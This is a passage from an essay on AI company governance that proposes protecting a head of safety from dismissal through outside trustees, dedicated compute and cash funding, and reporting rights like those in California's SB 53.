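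Allowing only outside trustees to dismiss the head of safety would address the most direct threat, since the chief executive could no longer do it alone. Anthropic's trustees would be natural candidates because they have no financial interest in the company, but they would need a new power over staff. OpenAI could give the role to the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. The rule would have to be in the charter or bylaws, and the trustees would need the right to enforce it in court. If it were only a promise in an employment contract, the company could break it and pay damages, because American courts rarely force a private employer to keep someone in a job.

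Separate funding is useful but hard to arrange. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superintelligence team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. Money would not have solved this if the company had no computers to spare. The funding arrangement would need to guarantee computing power and access to unreleased models as well as salaries. Staff paid in shares also gain from a profitable release, so part of the fund could replace those shares with cash.

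Other protections do not carry over to AI companies. A safety team has no legislature to question its critics and no general right to publish its findings. A party-balance rule would not distinguish employees who favour caution from those who favour speed. Even strong protection against dismissal cannot stop talented staff from leaving for a rival, which is much easier than moving from one nuclear regulator to another.

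As with public bodies, the case for protection is stronger for measuring risks than for deciding whether to accept them. A company could protect its head of safety's right to report directly to independent directors, and let those directors decide on releases rather than give the head of safety a veto. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, already protects part of this right. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing serious risks who report certain dangers to the authorities or to their superiors. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter, except with directors accused of wrongdoing.

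A rule that only outside trustees can dismiss a company's head of safety would also help protect that person from government pressure. If a president demanded the dismissal because the findings embarrassed him, the chief executive could truthfully say he had no power to do it. The president could still threaten the company's contracts, but he would have to persuade trustees who owned no shares in the company.
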